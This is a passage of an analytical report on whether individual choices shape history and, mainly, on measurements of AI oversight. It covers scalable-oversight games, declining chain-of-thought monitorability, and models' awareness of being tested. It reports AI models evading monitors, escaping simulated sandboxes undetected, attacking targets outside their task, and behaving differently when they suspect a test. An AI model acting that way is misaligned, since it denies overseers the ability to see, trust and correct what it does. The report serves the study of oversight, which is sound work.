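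Sweden illustrates how this might work. Its parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Parliament agreed to pay soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and a future finance minister compared railways to fortifications. Politicians had long known that trains could move troops, so they probably changed their minds because they had become more worried about defence. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building railways. But Milner and Solstad chose this case to illustrate their theory, so it can't show that other governments reasoned the same way.

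They studied how fast countries adopt technologies that already exist. For the invention of the same twenty technologies, they found no link with concentration.

### Simultaneous inventions

In 1922, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that the supply of talent changes little between generations while the stock of knowledge grows, so the state of knowledge should explain when inventions appear.

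In 1961 the American sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case in science and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them made by two people and 51 by three. Merton thought many apparently single discoveries would have been multiple if the first publication hadn't led others to stop work. He still thought genius mattered. The physicist Lord Kelvin had made at least 32 discoveries that some 30 other scientists, between them, also made independently, so Merton reasoned that without Kelvin the same work would have needed many people and perhaps more time.

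Critics object that such lists often count different inventions as one. Ogburn and Thomas credited the steamboat to five people, whose boats differed in design and whose work stretched over more than twenty years. The more precisely one describes an invention, the fewer people turn out to have made it. Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus used different notation, and British mathematicians kept Newton's for more than a century, which many historians think held them back. So even when an invention was inevitable, its form may have depended on who made it.

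Another objection is that failed and neglected lines of work leave little record. If only one person could have made a discovery, and she became a lawyer instead, no list of discoveries includes it. Merton had the same problem as Maas, because he started with multiple discoveries and had no sample of all discoveries to compare them with.

To show how much this matters, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price in 1963 imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. Some apples get one hand, some get several, and some get none.

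| People reaching for the same apple, or making the same discovery | Apples, by chance | Merton's discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

Price's model, in which people reach for apples at random, reproduces most of Merton's figures well. But of the 632 apples that anyone reaches for, only 264, or 42 percent, are chosen by more than one person, and over a third of all the apples are chosen by no one. Merton's data therefore fit a world in which most discoveries have one discoverer and many possible discoveries aren't made for a while. Someone may still pick the remaining apples later, so the model is better evidence that discoveries could have come at different times than that they could have been avoided permanently.

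### Leaders who died in office

The effect of a change of national leader on economic growth is hard to measure because the economy also affects who holds power. American presidents, for example, are less likely to win re-election in a recession, so growth may improve after a change of president simply because recessions end. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the previous year's growth.

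They found 57 such deaths with enough economic data among more than 1,100 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They wanted to know whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. It didn't rise or fall on average, since a good leader is as likely to die as a bad one.

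If growth varies from year to year with standard deviation *σ*, and leaders' effects on growth vary with standard deviation *θ*, then the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2*σ*²/5 by chance alone. Replacing a leader with an unrelated successor adds 2*θ*², so the actual variance should be 1 + 5*θ*²/*σ*² times the variance from chance alone. Jones and Olken measured a ratio of 1.31, and *σ* was about 6 percentage points, so *θ* is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 points a year. An extra 1.5 points a year for ten years makes an economy about 16 percent larger.

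If leaders made no difference, a ratio this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. A second test ranked each change against other periods in the same country, and its result would occur by chance less than 2 percent of the time. As expected, Jones and Olken found no effect when they moved the dates of the deaths five or six years earlier.

The effect came mainly from autocracies:

| | Deaths | Variance compared with luck | Estimated effect of leaders |
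|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 29 | 1.62 times | 2.1 points a year |
| Democracies | 22 | 1.00 times | None detected |

Among autocrats, the effect was clear for the nine who ruled without political parties but not detectable for the fifteen who had them. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where institutions are too weak to restrain them. However, nine leaders are a very small sample, and 22 democrats are too few to rule out a moderate effect. A democratic leader who dies is also often succeeded by a colleague from the same party. If the two would have governed alike, the method will detect no effect, even though a different election result might have changed a great deal.

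Some policies changed with the leader more than others. Jones and Olken found that inflation shifted after autocrats died, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

The study also can't identify which leaders mattered. Chinese growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards, but a change in any one country could be a coincidence. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. So leaders can matter in general even though nobody can say with much confidence whether a particular one did.

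### Assassins who missed

Leaders' deaths can change institutions as well as growth. Whether an assassination attempt succeeds often depends on luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, therefore compared countries whose leaders died in such attempts with countries whose leaders survived them. They collected data on 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader.

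Political institutions limited how much one leader could do, but a leader's death sometimes changed those institutions. After an autocrat's assassination, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the deaths, because an autocrat who survives an attempt may become more repressive. A move to democracy is closer to the subject of oversight than economic growth is, because it concerns whether rulers have to answer to anyone.

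### Chance where there are few players

Large samples can hide the fact that chance matters more in some fields than in others. Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that war and international politics are more subject to chance than other areas of policy. There are few armies, so luck doesn't average out. Armies are also tightly integrated, so a small shock can spread upwards through the whole organisation. And there is no world government to dampen the result.

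As an invented example, if luck moves the results of each school or army up or down by 10 points, it moves the average of 10,000 schools by only about a tenth of a point, but the average of four armies by about 5 points. This assumes that luck affects each one independently. A shock that hits all of them at once doesn't average out, however many there are.

Bendor and Shapiro use historical examples to explain why accidents might matter more in war, but they don't count how often accidents did. An accident is also different from a choice, so history can be unpredictable without anyone having much control over it. In September 1862, for example, Union soldiers in Maryland found a lost copy of General Lee's orders. The find helped their commander, but nobody on either side had chosen it.

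### From countries to AI companies

Frontier AI, like war, has few players, so one company's luck or bad judgement could affect the whole field. Some of those companies also resemble autocracies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, whereas most chief executives answer to a board that can dismiss them. If Jones and Olken's pattern holds for companies, replacing a founder who controls the votes should alter safety testing more than replacing an ordinary chief executive would.

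There is some evidence that individual leaders also affect how companies behave. Jones and Olken cite the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, who in 2003 followed top managers from one large American company to another and found that some investment and financial habits moved with them. But a founder who can ignore shareholders still has to respond to rivals, and may have more freedom to decide how many staff test a model than to delay its release by six months. Personal control is also as likely to produce weak oversight as strong. In Jones and Olken's study, economic growth improved after some autocrats died and worsened after others did.

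Milner and Solstad's results are more relevant to governments that use AI than to the companies that invent it. The two researchers list prohibitive safety standards among the barriers that governments put up against new technology, so a frightened government might well relax its safety rules for AI. It might equally adopt a technology fast and inspect it closely. Britain began inspecting new railways in 1840, while its network was growing quickly. Milner and Solstad counted kilometres of track, so their data don't show whether a line was inspected.

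A world in which the United States and China held most of the resources would count as highly concentrated by Milner and Solstad's measure, and in their data high concentration goes with slower technology adoption across the world. This is unexpected, because the two countries are usually described as being in a fierce AI race. Milner and Solstad add that a few dominant states can more easily agree to restrict a technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.

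Applying Jones and Olken's method to AI oversight would be difficult even with a good measure of oversight. They needed 57 deaths from 55 years of world history to detect an effect, and one of their two tests was still borderline. Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, and their chief executives seldom leave for reasons unrelated to how the company is doing.

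## Measurements of whether AI systems get harder to oversee as they improve

Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, but each has released several, so researchers can run the same test on successive models. If overseers do worse as models become more capable, regardless of who built them, capability growth is the likely cause. If models of similar capability differ a lot in how easy they are to check, developers' decisions matter too. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a new model usually differs from the last one in size, design and training at once.

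### A game between overseer and overseen

Many developers expect that people will eventually be unable to check the strongest AI systems unaided. One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems that people already trust supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well this works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to keep control and a Houdini, usually the more capable model, tries to defeat it.

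They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 percent. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9 percent.

The researchers measured each model's general ability separately from its skill at a game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected that small gains in general ability wouldn't help a model too weak to understand a game. Once a model understood the game, its skill should rise in a straight line with general ability until it played perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern, and the researchers then tested four games that resemble oversight more closely.

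| Game | The Guard's job | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success against a system 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | Guard | 9.4% |

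In three of the four games, general ability helped the overseer more than the system it was overseeing. In Debate and Wargames, smarter Houdinis hardly did better at all. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models mostly improved at writing faulty programs that still ran, and the faults in those programs were no harder to spot. So a Guard who stays a fixed distance behind would do better over time in most of these games as both players improve. The danger comes from a large gap, and the last column shows how poor the odds are when the gap is 400 points. (The Debate figure looks better only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.)

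The estimates in that column assume that developers use the number of steps that gives oversight the best chance of success. At each step, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Suppose a Guard beats an equally able Houdini ten times in eleven, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a system 400 points stronger, the Guard wins half the time. With an intermediate model 200 points up, each check succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. But if a Guard beats an equally able Houdini only half the time, the same intermediate step lowers the chance of success from 9 percent to about 6 percent. Extra steps therefore help only when the task favours the checker, and developers have some choice over which tasks they rely on.

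They also have some choice over how often to take the risk. If every new generation of systems carries a 1 percent chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 generations. Reaching that point takes less than six years at one generation a month, and 69 years at one a year.

The games are very different from real supervision. Engels and colleagues at MIT told the models to behave badly, whereas developers worry about bad behaviour that nobody asked for. The faults in the programs were often obvious to human readers. Acting out an escape in a story is also different from escaping, and the success rates depend on fitted lines that might not hold for much stronger models. The percentages are less informative than the overall pattern, which is that whether capability growth hurts the overseer depends on the task and on the capability gap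 between the overseer and the model it oversees.

### Written reasoning as a source of evidence

Overseers of current systems have an advantage that the Guard mostly lacked, because many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read that text and flag any plan to break the rules. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can tell from a system's visible reasoning and actions what it is doing and why.

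A model's written reasoning is useful for oversight because the model often can't do the task without it. Most people can add 7 and 5 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and anyone who reads the paper can follow their working. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work finding that language models similarly need the written steps as part of their computation when a task is hard enough. It also proposes ways to measure, with few resources, whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text covers the reasoning that matters.

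In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the opportunity to oversee models by reading their reasoning fragile, because models may not keep reasoning in plain language. A developer might change what training rewards, or adopt a design that does more of the reasoning without words. They recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and acknowledged that even good monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

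The position paper by Korbak and colleagues had 41 coauthors, Dafoe among them, from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It offers an argument rather than a measurement, but it shows that people at rival companies knew of the problem in July 2025, before most of the decline that others later measured. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warned that technical and commercial pressures could close this window.

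Even in 2025, models' written reasoning was incomplete. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

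### Monitorability during 2026

OpenAI began measuring the problem systematically in December 2025. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the bad behaviour and clears 90 percent of the good scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no good behaviour.

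In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at changing their written reasoning on request, which suggested that they would also be bad at keeping things out of it. In September, OpenAI ran more than 13,000 such tasks on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the results were less reassuring. For reasoning of roughly a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 percent of cases, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The figure was 16.1 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

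OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitorability fell from Sol to Astra, and that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and stressed that the findings came largely from tests in which it had asked for evasion. But monitorability also fell in its standard tests, which contain no such request, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the online essay *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease". A company has little reason to invent an unflattering result about its own flagship product, so this one deserves more trust than a flattering result would.

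OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but a model whose reasoning reveals less could also draw fewer flags. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

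OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found the opposite in simulated networks. Astra carried out a complete attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol, Financial Express reports. The behaviour became much rarer when the instructions listed exactly what was in scope. Both sets of results may be correct for the situations they tested, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's would have had the wrong impression of how Astra behaved in AISI's simulations.

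AISI has also produced the broadest outside check on monitorability. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would probably erode without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. By December, many of them were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Because the forecast came before the data, it is better evidence than an after-the-fact explanation would be, although AISI both made the forecast and judged the result.

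The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the December figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). One measure was the hardest mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. For earlier models, this was a problem that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for Astra. Models that can do more without written working leave less for a monitor to read.

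In another experiment, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, whereas no earlier model had reached 15 percent. The 45 percent figure comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. If all the remaining runs were attempts, about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

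The newest model in that experiment, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32 percent. This is worse than the older models but better than Mythos 5.2, so the results don't simply get worse with each release. The published figures don't show whether DERWENT's developer did something different or whether the model is just less capable.

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so models from three developers now show some kind of decline. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives a more pessimistic forecast, that this kind of monitoring will very likely stop serving its current purpose within a year.

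More text doesn't always help the monitor, either. Exame reports a security simulation in which AISI used a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have contained a plausible justification that led the monitor to dismiss real violations, or two models from the same family may miss the same things. AISI was also only partly independent as a tester, because it depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

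### Capability or design?

A decline in monitorability across several companies' models looks structural. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tried to separate the causes. It used two proxies for monitorability, how well a model reasons without writing its reasoning down and how well it controls what it writes.

Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. This is almost purely an effect of capability, because that stage trains models to predict text. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI concludes that as it scales up its models, they will become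 harder to monitor through their reasoning. But it calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, and the Russian business site Инк adds that in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors.

Developers choose a model's architecture, rewards and training data. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the design had not necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on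 an industry-wide standard because others might go further "even if OpenAI doesn't go further". That would make one company's design decision a condition that its rivals face.

Cost influences these decisions. According to Инк, OpenAI found in earlier research that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same answer. A company serving millions of customers would pay for that extra computing power on every query, while a rival that didn't care about monitoring could charge less or answer faster. Engineers could therefore measure, in this case, whether weakly overseen AI has a large advantage, which is the sixth premise from the discussion of Mechanize.

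### Models that recognise tests, and tests that run out

Most technical oversight consists of tests before release, which are useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this share rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. Because both figures come from the same run, they avoid some of the confusion of comparing different products. But they cover only one run, and OpenAI, the developer, took part in the study.

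Later rates are much higher, though they come from different tests and don't form a single series. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. In November 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of six models, which Exame summarises. In one test, the models said they suspected they were being tested in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts. In real use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 percent. Every model therefore mentioned a test more than twice as often when it was really in one. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in tests than in real use, and AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

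This measure depends on the same written reasoning that is becoming less informative. If a future model stops writing that it suspects a test, the measure won't show whether it still suspects one. OpenAI revised Astra's system card in September to clarify that it was counting only what the models put into words.

Tests can also become too easy. When a model passes nearly all of them, evaluators can tell that it is very capable but not how capable. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

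More funding would help with part of this, because METR or someone else could write longer tasks. But better models need longer tasks, which cost more because evaluators have to pay skilled people to do each one to find out how long it takes. Fifty 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of work for one full-time employee. If capability doubles every few months, the new tasks might be out of date soon after they are finished.

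### What developers can change

The easiest precaution is to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the graders used in training, which OpenAI tries to do. During reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's work, and the model learns to do whatever earns a high score. If the graders also have access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing.

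OpenAI discovered that some of its training had accidentally graded the reasoning, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have done much damage to monitorability. Redwood Research, an outside group, examined that conclusion in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry that the accident would otherwise have caused. This is mildly reassuring about small lapses, but it also means that nobody has shown how much difference it makes to avoid grading the reasoning. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but monitorability fell anyway. Either pursuing that goal wasn't enough to offset the effects of scale, or OpenAI gave it less weight than other aims when it chose Astra's design.

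The precaution can also conflict with other safety methods. The Frontier Model Forum points out that rewarding a model for each sound step in its reasoning might improve safety, but might require training on the text that monitors rely on. Future research may show that this is worth doing even if it makes models harder to monitor.

New evaluations are a clearer success, at least in that developers have funded them. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and its scoring code, so outsiders can repeat some of the measurements. Without such work, the decline in Astra might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as its models showed in the 2026 security incidents, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. It also reports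 that a fault it calls biased reasoning has become less common in its released models over time. It thinks changes to its training are responsible and offers some evidence.

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026 that most of this testing still takes place inside the companies. Adding a test after each failure also means the developer has no test for a failure until it has happened, though this is better than never adding one.

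The strongest evidence that oversight can keep up with AI capability comes from using AI to do the oversight research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* examined whether language models could speed up research on scalable oversight. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described a broader trial in which Claude worked on ten known faults in smaller models, including deception and flattery of users. Claude repeatedly proposed and tested changes to the models' training. It found fixes for all ten faults that improved the target scores without making the models less capable.

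To check whether Claude had only taught the models to pass particular tests, Anthropic tried the best methods on tests it had held back and on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. The methods still worked, including on models up to 4.7 times larger than those Claude had practised on. For deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. For example, a model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with Claude's method and 68 with the human method.

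These are Anthropic's measurements of its own system, and an independent group would need to repeat them before anyone relied on them heavily. They also concern how models behave, which is related to oversight but different from it, because a model that misbehaves less often isn't necessarily easier to catch when it does. The scores come from tests, so evaluation awareness may have affected them. A model 4.7 times larger than a small one may also still be far from the frontier.

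Even so, the study weakens the idea that safety work must fall behind because people are slow and models improve fast. If models can do the research, each advance also helps the overseers, as it did in most of the games Engels and colleagues ran. How much it helps depends partly on how much computing power a company assigns to safety research when its product teams want the same machines. It also depends on whether people can check the automated researchers' work, which gets harder as those researchers become more capable.

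## How far the capability trend depends on decisions, and how fast capability spreads

If more capable models are harder to oversee, it matters whether anyone can slow the growth of capability. Each point on a graph of AI progress is a model that some company paid for, trained and chose to release, even though the graphs look smooth enough to suggest that nobody can slow the trend.

### What the growth measures cover

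The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. If the trend has held, the best public model in mid-November 2026 would score about 168, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174.

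A high score on the index doesn't mean a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

The length of tasks models can complete in METR's tests has grown by about ten times a year, compared with three times before 2024, according to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*. The essay forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending. That forecast is hard to check because METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models. The series also has gaps. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it introduced its current tasks in January, and it warns that it may skip some releases entirely.

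### Who sped up, and when

Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, splits the trend by company and finds that the acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The apparently industry-wide acceleration therefore began with one company's change of method.

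OpenAI's choice probably affected when reasoning models appeared more than whether they would. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. But DeepSeek knew by then that the approach worked, so R1 doesn't show how soon anyone would have tried it without OpenAI's example. Merton had the same difficulty with discoveries that other scientists stopped pursuing once someone had published them.

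People disagree about why Anthropic's progress later accelerated. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated the company from inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI systems' own work on AI research probably explained most of the increase. nostalgebraist suspects the cause was that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, in which case the acceleration happens once per company and then stops. If METR is right, faster progress may produce still faster progress, and a decision to slow down would have to come early to have much effect. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

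### Money, chips and methods

Figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, can be used to estimate how much of the growth in training computation comes from spending. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the last two figures gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in computation, although the figures cover somewhat different periods. If budgets had stayed flat while chips improved, training computation would have doubled about every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

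Most of the growth in computation therefore came from decisions to spend more. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But few boards would have refused to spend more, because a company that kept its budget flat would have fallen far behind within two years.

Past decisions also limit present ones. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the computing power available in 2028 depends on contracts that companies have already signed. Meta expects one site, Hyperion, to have as much computing power as 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known data centre today.

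Some limits will arrive without anyone choosing them. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5. Unless developers train for longer, the share of new chips that the largest run needs will double each year. If that share started at 1 percent, it would exceed 100 percent after seven years.

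Developers also learn to get the same capability from less computation, which is usually called algorithmic efficiency. DeepSeek's V3, for example, outperformed Meta's Llama 3 with about a tenth of the training computation. Epoch AI estimates such gains by combining its index with data on the computation each model used, and statistically separating improvement due to more computation from improvement due to better software.

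A government would find it much harder to restrict improvements in efficiency than chips, because new methods spread through papers, blog posts and people who change jobs. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Limits on computation would therefore also reduce what developers gain from new methods.

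### What a company, a state or a coalition could change

One company can do little to change the public trend if a rival is close behind. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when OpenAI released it, and the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Without Astra, the best public score would have been two points lower, less than two months' progress at the current rate.

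A leading AI company may have more influence through the companies that learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that American companies have already proved, or buy the same specialised training material more cheaply. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people think. The estimate of 13 to 14 months is speculative, because nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to copy.

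ChinaTalk also notes that each step up in capability needs several times more computation than the last, so a large cut in computation delays progress less than its size suggests. A company that gives up half its training computation falls back one doubling, or 5.2 months at the current pace, and its computation can then grow as fast as before. To slow the trend for longer, a rule would have to limit how fast computation grows each year. If it grew 2.5 times a year, as chip sales do, it would double every nine months instead of every 5.2.

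American export controls on chips are the main attempt by a state to limit another country's access to one of these inputs. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make some of that equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. The controls have any effect only because so few companies can make the chips or the equipment.

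Smugglers evade export controls on chips, and governments change their minds about them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. In April 2025 the American government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Even so, China remains short of chips, which is probably one reason its developers depend so much on following others. The controls are a structural factor for Chinese companies, even though an American president can choose to reverse them within months.

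Local limits on data centres have a weaker effect. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under stricter conditions. Meanwhile, developers built many data centres just across the border, in the Malaysian state of Johor. A town or county that refuses a site can protect its own water and electricity supply, but it mostly changes where the computing happens. The effect on capability would be larger if many places refused at once, especially those with spare electricity, because a company starting again elsewhere may lose much of the two years that construction takes.

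### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the security incidents of that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training and testing. Nobody can yet tell from the indices whether this slowed progress. At a trend of 14 points a year, a two-week pause would lower the expected score by about half a point, while Epoch's interval for mid-November is almost ten points wide. Even a three-month halt across the whole frontier would have lowered the expected score only from 168 to about 164.5, the bottom of that interval. Scores also change when Epoch recalculates them. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 in one edition of the index and 153.1 in another.

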